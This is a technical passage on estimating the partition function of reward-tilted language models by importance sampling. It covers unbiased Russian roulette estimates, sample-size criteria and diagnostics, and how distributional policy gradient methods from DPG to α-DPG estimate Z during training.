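On average, the scaling exactly makes up for the missing terms, so $\hat L$ is an unbiased estimate of $\log Z$. Physicists call this kind of random truncation Russian roulette.

Luo and colleagues wanted an unbiased estimate because ordinary lower bounds can fail when a training objective rewards a small $\log Z$, or in their case a small log-likelihood. An optimizer given only a lower bound can improve such an objective by loosening the bound. They demonstrated this by fitting a latent variable model to a two-dimensional, funnel-shaped target distribution. Unless the log-mean-exp estimate used many samples, training eventually increased the bias, and the estimated KL divergence fell to impossible values far below zero. With the unbiased estimate, training was noisy but converged.

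Unbiasedness again comes with higher variance. *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) shows that stopping too soon gives a high and possibly infinite variance. Stopping late takes a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues found that the best balance according to their theory, $\Pr(K\ge k) = 1/k$, requires an infinite number of terms on average and still has no proven bound on the variance. They therefore kept this rule up to $k = 80$ and cut the probabilities by a tenth at each step after that, which reduces the expected number of terms to about five. The estimate remains unbiased, but its variance is not guaranteed to be finite.

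The gains were small in their tests on images of handwritten characters. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, models trained with an average of 50 terms reached a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 84.40 with the unbiased estimate, 84.50 with the plain lower bound and 84.75 with the jackknife. With five terms, the unbiased estimate reached 85.09 and the plain bound 85.28. These figures measure how useful each estimate was for training, not how accurate it was. Training with the unbiased estimate also involved clipping very large gradients, which reintroduces a little bias.

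On the hard problem, random truncation would return 0 in about 95% of runs, because it typically draws only a handful of samples and all of them fail. If instead the first 49 samples fail, the fiftieth is correct, and the method stops there, the only nonzero term is the last one, $\Delta_{49} = \log(1 + 147.4/50) \approx 1.37$. The method reaches this term with probability 1/49, so it multiplies the term by 49. The estimate is then about 67, while the true value is 0.906.

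## How many samples an estimate needs

No correction can make up for responses that were never sampled, so the only remedy is to draw more. The number needed depends on how far the target distribution is from the proposal. The two standard measures of that distance can give sample sizes that differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

### The variance criterion

The relative variance of $\hat Z$ is $\mathrm{CV}^2/N$, so a typical relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes about

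$$N = \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. The hard problem has a $\mathrm{CV}^2$ of 35.1, so an error of 10% takes about 3,500 samples. This is the variance criterion: $N$ should be well above $\mathrm{CV}^2$.

Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) prove a similar result in *Importance Sampling* for estimates of averages under the target. These estimates weight each sample by its share of the total weight. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most $4\rho/N$ for every $N$, where $\rho = 1 + \mathrm{CV}^2$.

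The same $\rho$ has a simple relation to the KL divergence. Let $u(y) = w(y)/Z = \pi^*(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$ be the normalized weight, which averages 1 over samples from the proposal. Then

$$1+\mathrm{CV}^2 = \mathbb{E}_q[u^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u] \;\ge\; \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log u]\big) = e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q)}.$$

The second equality holds because $qu = \pi^*$, and the inequality is Jensen's. So $1+\mathrm{CV}^2$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q)}$ and can be far larger.

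### The KL rule

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the smaller number is often the right one. Write $L = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,q)$, and let $Y$ be a response drawn from the target. If $N = e^{L+t}$ for some $t \ge 0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat Z}{Z}-1\right| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\big(\log u(Y) > L + t/2\big)}.$$

If instead $N = e^{L-t}$, then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

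$$\Pr\left(\frac{\hat Z}{Z} \ge 1-\delta\right) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{\Pr\big(\log u(Y) \le L - t/2\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

The average of $\log u(Y)$ is $L$. When $\log u(Y)$ stays close to $L$, both right-hand sides are small for moderate $t$, so the estimate is good with somewhat more than $e^L$ samples and bad with somewhat fewer.

The proof uses the fact that, under the proposal, any set of responses contributes an amount to the average of $u$ equal to the set's probability under the target. It first treats the case of too few samples, using a threshold $a = e^{L-t/2}$, which is larger than $N$. Since $u$ averages 1, a sample has $u > a$ with probability at most $1/a$, by Markov's inequality. The chance that any of the $N$ samples does is therefore at most $N/a = e^{-t/2}$. If none does, the estimate includes only responses with $u \le a$, which account for a fraction $\Pr(u(Y)\le a)$ of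 $Z$. That fraction is small if the target's log weights cluster around $L$, so $\hat Z$ is usually far below $Z$.

With enough samples, the threshold is $a = e^{L+t/2}$, which is now smaller than $N$. Responses with weights above $a$ contribute little to $Z$ because the target rarely produces them. For the remaining responses, the average of $u^2$ is at most $a$ times the average of $u$, so it is at most $a$. Their contribution to the estimate therefore has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{a/N} = e^{-t/4}$, the first term of the bound.

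Chatterjee and Diaconis did not optimize the constants, so their theorem gives the scale of $N$ but not an exact sample size. How far $N$ has to be above $e^L$ depends on the spread of $\log u(Y)$. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) showed that, for a sequence of increasingly hard problems, $\hat Z/Z$ converges to 1 if and only if $u(Y)/N$ converges to 0. This means $N$ has to grow faster than the normalized weight of a typical response from the target. They state the result for probabilities of rare events, but the proof only needs weights that average 1, so it also covers partition functions.

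None of this contradicts Agapiou and colleagues, whose criterion is sufficient and covers a whole class of averages. According to *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), the number of samples needed depends on which functions are being averaged. Estimating $Z$ involves only the constant function 1.

### Gaussian rewards

Suppose that the rewards of base-model responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $\lambda\sigma = 5$, for example because $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Exponential tilting shifts the mean of a normal distribution without changing its standard deviation, and here it puts the target's mean reward five standard deviations above the base model's.

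The KL divergence is then $(\lambda\sigma)^2/2 = 12.5$, and the relative variance is $e^{(\lambda\sigma)^2} - 1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) also gives this formula for the KL divergence. With base-model samples, the KL rule requires $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000, samples, and the variance criterion requires about $e^{25}$, or $7\times10^{10}$.

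The two numbers differ because they depend on different responses. Most of $Z$ comes from rewards around five standard deviations above the mean. The variance depends on the squared weight, which doubles the tilt, so most of it comes from rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean. About one base-model response in $10^{23}$ scores that high, so no realistic run will include one. The variance is large mainly because a run that did include one would greatly overestimate $Z$. The error of an ordinary run is much smaller than the variance suggests.

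The KL rule underestimates the number of samples needed here, though. The table shows how much of $Z$ comes from responses whose reward is in the top $1/N$ for the base model. A typical run with $N$ samples contains few or none of these responses.

| Samples $N$ | Reward exceeded once in $N$ (standard deviations above the mean) | Share of $Z$ from higher rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.15 | 99.99% |
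| 1,000 | 3.09 | 97% |
| 270,000 | 4.48 | 70% |
| $10^9$ | 6.00 | 16% |
| $7\times10^{10}$ | 6.66 | 5% |

With 270,000 samples, a typical estimate of $Z$ is too low by a factor of about three, so $\log Z$ is too low by roughly 1. If the average reward is zero, $\log Z$ is 12.5, and an error of 1 is acceptable for some purposes. Estimating $Z$ to within about 10% requires a sample size much closer to the one given by the variance criterion. The log weights have a standard deviation of 5, so each standard deviation of margin added to the KL rule multiplies the required sample size by $e^5$, or about 150.

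Real rewards may not have normal tails. If no response scores more than four standard deviations above the mean, $Z$ is smaller than the formula gives and easier to estimate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used base-model samples to estimate $Z$, the attainable reward gain and the KL divergence on a safety task and a summarization task. Ten or a hundred samples gave values that were too low, and about 1,000 were enough. Part of the shortfall occurs because a KL divergence estimated by reweighting $N$ samples can't exceed $\log N$, which is 2.3 for ten samples, 4.6 for a hundred and 6.9 for a thousand. That 1,000 samples were enough suggests their targets were much closer to the base model than the one in this example.

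### Rare successes

The KL rule does worse on the hard problem with rewards of 0 or 1, a pass rate of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.2$. Correct responses contribute 1.48 of the total $Z = 2.47$, so the target gives them a probability of 0.60. Their normalized weight is $148.4/2.474 \approx 60$, and that of wrong responses is about 0.40. With the base model as the proposal,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 0.60\log 60 + 0.40\log 0.40 \approx 2.09,$$

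and $e^{2.09}$ is about 8. But eight samples usually contain no correct response.

This example does not meet the theorem's condition, so it does not contradict the theorem. Under the target, $\log u$ is 4.09 for correct responses and −0.91 for wrong ones, and its standard deviation of 2.45 is larger than its mean. The figure of 8 is the geometric mean of the weights 60 and 0.40 under the target's probabilities, and no response has a weight near it. The wrong responses are easy to sample and lower this mean, but they do not make the correct responses easier to find.

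The condition of Beh and colleagues gives a better answer. A typical response from the target is a correct one with a weight of 60, so $N$ has to be well above 60. For a general $\beta$, the normalized weight of a correct response is

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{Z} = \frac{1}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}},$$

which rises towards $1/p$ as $\beta$ shrinks. The practical scale is therefore $1/p$, the average number of samples it takes to find one success. A hundred samples still miss every success in 37% of runs; 300 samples do so in 5%.

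Whether the KL rule gives this answer depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, nearly all of the target's probability is on correct responses, the log weights hardly vary, and $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 100, as it should be. At $\beta = 1$, the correct responses hardly matter, because they make up less than 3% of $Z$ and missing them all lowers the estimate of $\log Z$ by only 0.017. The rule is misleading at intermediate values of $\beta$, where the target splits its probability between correct and incorrect responses.

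### Long responses

With base-model samples and a checker, the length of a response has no direct effect on the spread of the weights, since the weight is just $e^{r/\beta}$. This changes when the samples come from another model. The weight then contains the ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/q$, which is a product over tokens:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{q(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

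*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a product of the same kind to reweight whole training examples. The logarithm of this product is a sum of $T$ terms. If the terms are roughly independent, the variance of the sum is proportional to $T$ and its standard deviation to $\sqrt T$. Agapiou and colleagues show that with $T$ independent and identical components, the variance criterion is $\rho_T = \rho_1^T$.

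An example from Chatterjee and Diaconis applies to a language model with a vocabulary of two tokens. The base model picks the first token with probability 0.7 at every step, the proposal picks it with probability 0.5, and every reward is zero, so $Z = 1$. Each token adds 0.082 to the KL divergence and multiplies $\rho$ by 1.16. For responses of 100 tokens, the KL rule requires about 3,700 samples and the variance criterion about 2.8 million. For 1,000 tokens, even the KL rule requires more than $10^{35}$.

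A gap between 0.7 and 0.5 is large for two versions of the same model, but small gaps also compound over many tokens. Over 8,192 tokens, a base model at 0.51 and a proposal at 0.50 give a $\mathrm{CV}^2$ of about 25, which is manageable. If the base model is at 0.55 instead, $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is about $10^{35}$.

Real models differ more at some tokens than at others. Where both put nearly all their probability on the same next token, the ratio is close to 1 and barely changes the weight. Agapiou and colleagues make the general point that high dimension does no harm by itself if most components barely affect the weight.

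A policy partway through training can therefore be a better or a worse proposal than the base model. Its log weight is $r/\beta$ plus the log ratio. In a policy close to the target, responses with high rewards have low ratios, and the two terms nearly cancel. But if training has also changed the policy's wording in ways that have nothing to do with reward, those changes only add noise, and more of it in longer responses. (Annealing, which goes from the proposal to the target in small steps, lowers the number of samples required.)

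### Checks on a finished sample

In practice nobody knows $\mathrm{CV}^2$ or the KL divergence in advance, and people judge an estimate from the weights they have. The usual check is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals $N$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. For large $N$ it is close to $N/\rho$.

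On the hard problem, if all eight samples fail, their weights all equal 1 and the ESS is 8 out of 8. If one sample succeeds, the ESS drops to 1.1. A run with 1,000 samples, ten of them correct, gives a very good estimate of $Z$ but has an ESS of only 28, or 2.8% of the sample. Ranking these runs by ESS as a fraction of sample size would therefore put the run with eight failures first.

A low ESS is thus a reason for concern, but a high ESS is reassuring only if other evidence shows that the sample covers the target. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* proposes a version of ESS based on the KL divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights. This version also gives an ESS of 8 out of 8 when every sample fails.

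The sample variance of the weights has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any chosen tolerance, this check very probably passes by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. The sample size in the proof is about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters only in principle, but they also show the problem at realistic sizes. In the two-token example with 100 tokens, the estimated standard deviation was a misleading guide to the actual error over runs of up to a million samples.

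Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and accepting the sample size if the average is below, say, 0.01. With eight samples the share is at least 1/8, so the test never accepts them. The test can also accept too few samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this with an example much like a rare success, in which half of the target's probability is on one response that the proposal hardly ever produces. For a checker with $\beta = 0.05$ and a pass rate of one in a million, 1,000 samples give an average share of about 0.002, so the test accepts them, but the estimate of $\log Z$ is 0 in 99.9% of those runs when the true value is 6.2.

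The most developed check looks at the shape of the upper tail. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. They use the top 20% of the sample or the top $3\sqrt N$ weights, whichever is fewer. The fitted shape parameter $\hat k$ measures how heavy the tail is: a distribution with shape $k > 0$ has finite moments only up to order $1/k$, so the variance is infinite once $k$ exceeds 1/2. They replace the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted curve, and they advise against trusting the result if

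$$\hat k > \min\left(1 - \frac{1}{\log_{10} N},\; 0.7\right).$$

The limit is 0.5 for 100 samples and reaches 0.7 at about 2,000. R Documentation's *pareto-k-diagnostic*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, also gives this rule, as a replacement for earlier fixed limits of 0.5 and 0.7.

This check works well for the Gaussian example. All moments of those weights are finite, and the true $k$ is 0. But over the range that 1,000 samples cover, the weights rise as steeply as those of a distribution with $k$ above 1, so the fit should produce a clear warning. Vehtari and colleagues intend the check to warn in such cases, because they observe that even bounded weights can behave, at any practical sample size, as if their variance were infinite. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same tail model in policy training to limit extreme ratios during the update instead of smoothing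 them afterwards.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the Pareto fit is of little use because its theory is meant for weights that vary smoothly, and here they take only two values. In a sample of 100 with no success, the twenty largest weights all equal 1, so there is no tail to fit. Eight samples are too few whatever the rewards, as the rule would fit the curve to a single weight. The number of successes is a more useful check.

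### What no sample can certify

All these checks miss responses that are absent from the sample, and a theorem in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows why a cleverer check would have the same problem without further assumptions. Suppose a distribution $P$ is known completely, but $Q$ is known only through $N$ samples. Then a lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ that holds with high confidence for every possible $P$ and $Q$ can rarely exceed $\log N$.

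The proof replaces $Q$ with a mixture,

$$\tilde Q = \left(1-\frac1N\right)Q + \frac1N P.$$

This mixture gives every outcome at least $1/N$ of its probability under $P$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde Q) \le \log N$. With probability at least 1/4, $N$ samples from $\tilde Q$ include none from the $P$ part, and then they have the same distribution as $N$ samples from $Q$. A method that often reported that the divergence exceeds $\log N$ on samples from $Q$ would therefore report this too often on samples from $\tilde Q$, for which it is false.

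The KL rule requires more than $N$ samples exactly when the divergence exceeds $\log N$. So without assumptions about the distributions, we can't tell with confidence from $N$ samples that the rule requires more than $N$.

The theorem limits what can be guaranteed about an estimate, but an estimate may be accurate without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos say that knowledge of the particular distributions might make it possible to avoid the limit. Some such knowledge is available for language models, because we can compute the proposal's probabilities and often know the range of the rewards.

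With rewards of 0 or 1 and base-model samples, the only unknown is the pass rate $p$, and statisticians have long had confidence intervals for it that are valid at any $N$. If all eight of eight attempts fail, $p$ is below 0.31 with 95% confidence. At $\beta = 0.2$, this puts $\log Z$ between 0 and 3.85. That interval is valid but wide, since $\log Z$ can be at most 5. Ten successes in 1,000 attempts give a 95% interval for $\log Z$ of about 0.54 to 1.31, around the true value of 0.906.

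An upper bound on $\log Z$ is harder to get than a lower bound. For any proposal, $\log\hat Z - 3$ is a lower bound with 95% confidence, because large overestimates are rare. An upper bound has to allow for responses that weren't sampled. $N$ samples can easily miss a group of correct responses with a total probability of $1/N$, which adds about $e^{1/\beta}/N$ to $Z$. If all $N$ samples fail, the upper bound on $\log Z$ therefore can't be much below $1/\beta - \log N$. At $\beta = 0.05$, $\log Z$ can be as high as 20, and even after 1,000 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound is still 14.2. The soft optimal value $V^* = \beta\log Z$ could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.71.

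## Estimating Z from policy samples in distributional policy gradients

When successes are rare, a policy in training can be a better source of samples than the base model, because it succeeds more often as it approaches the target. Since 2019, several related methods have estimated $Z$ from such samples while training the policy to minimize the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, or a related divergence. How much an error in $Z$ harms training depends on the divergence and on whether there is one prompt or many.

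### Distributional policy gradients

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, started from a target distribution that they could not easily sample from, but whose unnormalized probability $P(y)$ they could compute for any text. In their experiments, $P$ was a base model's probability times the exponential of a weighted sum of features of the text, so the target was a reward-tilted language model with $\beta = 1$. There were no prompts, so there was only one $Z$.

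Their method, distributional policy gradient (DPG), uses importance sampling to replace the target's samples with samples from a proposal $q$:

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \frac1Z\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

Each step draws a text from $q$, computes its weight $P(y)/q(y)$, and raises the policy's log-probability of that text in proportion to the weight.

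Parshakova and colleagues first used the policy as the proposal $q$, but training had difficulty converging, probably in part because the sampling distribution kept changing. They then held $q$ fixed and replaced it with the current policy only when the policy had lower perplexity on held-out data.

The gradient updates do not require $Z$. The factor $1/Z$ multiplies every gradient by the same number, so omitting it has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by a running measure of its size, largely cancel this effect.

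The experiments used random strings of 30 bits that all contained a fixed pattern. With 500 training strings, the DPG policy's cross-entropy on test strings was on average 24% lower than the base model's, and it produced the pattern about 280 times as often. With 20,000 training strings, the base model was already good and DPG barely improved on it. The experiments used $Z$ only to check the policy. An importance sampling estimate of $Z$ gave the cross-entropy of the target itself, and the policy's cross-entropy was extremely close to that value. The policy came equally close to a second target, which was simple enough for an exact calculation.

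### A running average over training

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied DPG to GPT-2. Some targets keep only the base-model texts that pass a filter, such as containing a given word, and $Z$ is the fraction of base-model samples that pass. Others control the distribution as a whole, for example by requiring that half of generated biographies be about women. For these, $P(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(y)}$, where $\phi$ lists features of the text and $\lambda$ is a vector of coefficients. They fit $\lambda$ so that the average features of reweighted base-model samples match the requirement. After that, $\lambda$ and $Z$ stay fixed.

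They had no held-out data from the target, so they needed another way to decide when to replace the proposal. They estimated the distance from the target to the policy and to the proposal, using either of two formulas:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) = -\log Z + \frac1Z\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\log\frac{P(y)}{\pi(y)}\right],$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi^*,\pi) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left|\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)} - \frac{P(y)}{Z\,q(y)}\right|.$$

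The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Both formulas contain $Z$. Khalifa and colleagues estimated it from each batch of $K$ samples and averaged over all the batches so far:

$$\bar Z_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat Z_i, \qquad \hat Z_i = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{P(y_{i,k})}{q_i(y_{i,k})}, \qquad y_{i,k}\sim q_i.$$

The batches are not independent, because earlier samples shape the policy and so the later proposals. The average is unbiased all the same. By the time the algorithm draws batch $i$, the proposal $q_i$ is settled, and an importance sampling estimate is unbiased for any fixed proposal that meets the support condition. So

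$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Z_i \mid \text{earlier batches}\big] = Z$$

whatever the earlier batches contained. Averaging over them gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat Z_i] = Z$, and therefore $\mathbb{E}[\bar Z_n] = Z$.

The argument holds only if $Z$ is fixed and the weights are chosen in advance. If training also updates the reward or the base model, $Z$ changes and the average mixes estimates of different numbers. Giving more weight to the batches with the smallest sample variance would reintroduce bias, since a batch with no successes has a sample variance of zero.

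For the same reason, errors in different batches are uncorrelated, so the variance of $\bar Z_n$ is the sum of the batches' variances divided by $n^2$. Poor early batches can dominate this sum. For example, suppose a filter has a base pass rate of 0.001 and the policy always keeps passing texts in their original proportions. When a fraction $s$ of the policy's texts pass, the relative variance of a weight is $1/s - 1$, which is 999 at the start and 1 when half of the texts pass. With ten batches at $s = 0.001$ and ninety at $s = 0.5$, the relative variance of the average is about $1.01/K$. Discarding the first ten batches, by a rule fixed beforehand, would reduce it to about $0.011/K$.

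### What the replacement test needs

In the KL version of the test, the value of $Z$ turns out not to matter. Subtracting the proposal's divergence from the policy's cancels $-\log Z$ and leaves

$$\frac1Z\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right].$$

The sign of this difference is the same for every positive $Z$, so even a badly wrong estimate leads to the same decisions. The total variation test depends on $Z$. Khalifa and colleagues compared both tests against a fixed proposal on three words, which appeared in about one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts. Over 10,000 updates with three random seeds, training converged at similar speeds with either test. It was much slower with the fixed proposal, especially for the rarer words.

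The divergence estimates are more sensitive to errors in $Z$. Suppose the base pass rate is 0.001 and the policy now succeeds half the time, with correct texts in the right proportions. The true divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the formula reaches it by adding 6.91 and −6.21. If the estimate of $Z$ is half the true value and the expectation is exact, the result is −4.8. If the estimate is twice the true value, the result is 3.1. Using the same samples for both terms avoids most of this problem because their errors partly cancel, but combining a running average of $Z$ with a fresh batch does not. The steady fall in divergence that the paper reports, averaged over 17 filtering tasks, is therefore better evidence that the policy moved toward the target than of its exact distance from it.

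### Divergences that depend on the normalized ratio

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended DPG to the f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of the KL divergence. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, when the policy gives positive probability to every text, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta D_f(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

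In f-DPG, the quantity $-f'$ acts as a reward, called a pseudo-reward. It depends on the ratio $u = \pi^*/\pi_\theta = P/(Z\pi_\theta)$, so computing it generally requires $Z$. To estimate $Z$, f-DPG averages the estimates from successive policies.

An estimate of $cZ$ instead of $Z$ replaces $u$ with $u/c$. The effect on the pseudo-reward, leaving out constants that are the same for every text, depends on the divergence:

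| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Effect of estimating $cZ$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u$ | Divides it by $c$ |
| Reverse KL | $\log u$ | Subtracts $\log c$ from it |
| Total variation | $+\tfrac12$ if $u>1$, $-\tfrac12$ if $u<1$ | Moves the threshold from 1 to $c$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log(1+u)$ | Changes it to $\log(1+u/c)$ |

An error in the estimate of $Z$ rescales the gradient step when the objective is the forward KL, as in the original DPG. With the reverse KL, which ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes, the error adds the same constant to every pseudo-reward. This does not change the average gradient, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ averages zero over the policy's own samples.

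With total variation, an error in the estimate of $Z$ can stop training early. If the estimate is half of $Z$, the probabilities that the policy should match add up to 2. Any policy whose probabilities are below these values for every text earns a reward of $+\tfrac12$ on every text, so its average gradient is zero even if it is far from the target.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two KL divergences, is less sensitive to error in the estimate of $Z$. When $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$, every text has the same ratio $1/c$ and so the same pseudo-reward, and the average gradient is zero, as it should be. The error still changes the path of training. A large underestimate of $Z$ makes the pseudo-reward $\log(1+u/c)$ roughly $\log u$ plus a constant, as for the reverse KL, and a large overestimate makes it roughly $u/c$, as for the forward KL. If the policy cannot represent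 the target exactly, the error also changes which approximation training converges to.

Go and colleagues tested these divergences mainly on a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. For one target, the reward was the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's probability $\phi(y)$, with $\beta = 0.1$, so $Z$ was the average of $\phi(y)^{10}$ under the base model. On this task, training on the reverse KL lowered only the reverse KL, while training on any of the other three divergences lowered all four.

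Four other tasks required a particular word, with base frequencies from one in 1,000 down to eight in a million. Forward KL did worst on these tasks, even when they measured the results in forward KL. They suspect that the high variance of its pseudo-reward is the cause. For the rarest word, $u$ is about 125,000 for a successful text at the start of training and zero for every other text. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward for the same success is about 11.7. Halving the estimate of $Z$ would raise it only to 12.4, so a rough estimate is enough for this divergence, although it does need $Z$ in principle.

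In an ablation study on the word "amazing", Go and colleagues found that the estimates of $Z$ converged to the true value. This is direct evidence that the method can work, but it covers only one target with one $Z$, so every sample drawn during training contributes to the same average. The reference value is also uncertain. Both GPT-2 papers give the word's frequency as about one in 1,000, but Khalifa and colleagues also report finding it in 4,600 of a million texts sampled from the model, possibly because the texts differed in length.

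### One Z for each prompt

With many prompts, the forward KL becomes sensitive to errors in $Z$, because the factor $1/Z(x)$ differs between prompts and a single learning rate cannot absorb it. Conditional DPG, the method in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore divides each prompt's gradient by the sum of a small constant and an estimate of $Z(x)$ computed from $M$ policy responses to that prompt.

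The paper compared this with using the same constant for all prompts, which gives more weight to the prompts that the base model already handles well. The optimum would still be the same for a policy that could match every target exactly, but a real model with limited capacity and training time fits the hard prompts less well.

The tasks were translation with numbers written as digits, summaries with at least four named entities that all appear in the source, and Python functions that compile or follow a style guide. Training used 5,000 prompts per task, with $M = 32$ for translation and summarization and $M = 64$ for code. In translation, a separate estimate of $Z(x)$ for each prompt raised the share of outputs meeting the requirement from 0.6% to about 70%, while a single constant for all prompts did much worse. In summarization, the constant was worse on all metrics and less stable. The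 gap was much smaller for code, especially for compilability. The paper attributes the difference between summarization and code to $Z(x)$ varying more across prompts in summarization.

A separate estimate only partly corrects the weighting, because the same $M$ responses supply both the gradient and the estimate of $Z(x)$. At the start of training, the policy is the base model and every correct response has a weight of 1. With $k$ successes, $\hat Z = k/M$, and dividing by it turns the gradient into a plain average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct responses. With no successes, the gradient is zero. A prompt with pass rate $p$ therefore counts, on average, $1-(1-p)^M$ times as much as it should:

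| Pass rate $p$ | Exact $Z$ | Estimate from 32 samples | Estimate from 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

With 32 samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 gets about four times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.01. The ratio rises to 24 with four samples, and to fifty if $Z$ is constant.

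The same few samples also make the measured divergence too low for hard prompts. The paper estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ from policy samples using the estimated $Z(x)$, so a prompt with no successes among its samples contributes zero, as it would under a perfect policy. For the translation task, the true average divergence at the start was at least $\log(1/0.006) \approx 5.1$. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.006, an estimate from 32 samples per prompt would average about 0.6. The paper reports that training nearly halved the estimated divergence. If the evaluation used as few samples as training did, the true reduction may well have been larger.

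A running average for each prompt would help, but conditional DPG visits a typical prompt only about six times over 1,000 rounds, using 32 of its 5,000 prompts per round.

### Pass rates from four samples

Kruszewski and colleagues brought this approach to mathematical reasoning in December 2025. Their target keeps only correct answers, so $Z(x)$ is the pass rate. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences with a parameter $\alpha$ that runs from the forward KL at 0 to the reverse KL at 1. The pseudo-reward is

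$$\min\left(u^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right),$$

minus a baseline, the average pseudo-reward of the other responses to the same problem. The cap of 10 limits the variance, and they report that training without it is unstable when $\alpha$ is about 0.5 or less.

If neither the cap nor the baseline interferes, an error in a problem's $Z$ only rescales that problem's gradient, because estimating $Z$ as $cZ$ divides $u^{1-\alpha}$ by $c^{1-\alpha}$. An estimate a hundred times too large shrinks the gradient by less than half a percent at $\alpha = 0.999$, but by a factor of about 32 at $\alpha = 0.25$.

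The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The dataset had about 10,000 problems, including 200 held out for testing. Each of the 200 training steps sampled four responses to each of 128 problems. The method estimated $Z(x)$ from the same four responses, so it needed no extra samples, and it set a floor of 0.0001 on the estimate.

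The base model solved 55.3% of the test problems in a single attempt and 86.5% within 256 attempts. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares each response with the others in its group, raised the single-attempt rate to 70.0% but lowered the 256-attempt rate to 81.0%. With $\alpha = 0.25$, α-DPG solved 88.5% within 256 attempts, the most of any method tested but only four more problems than the base model. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it solved about as many problems in a single attempt as the reinforcement learning methods.

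Kruszewski and colleagues then tested whether a better estimate of $Z$ would help. They sampled 128 responses to each problem from the base model before training, used the share of correct ones as $Z(x)$ throughout training, and compared the resulting models with those trained on four-sample estimates. The 128-sample version had no clear advantage, so they kept the four-sample version, which required less compute.

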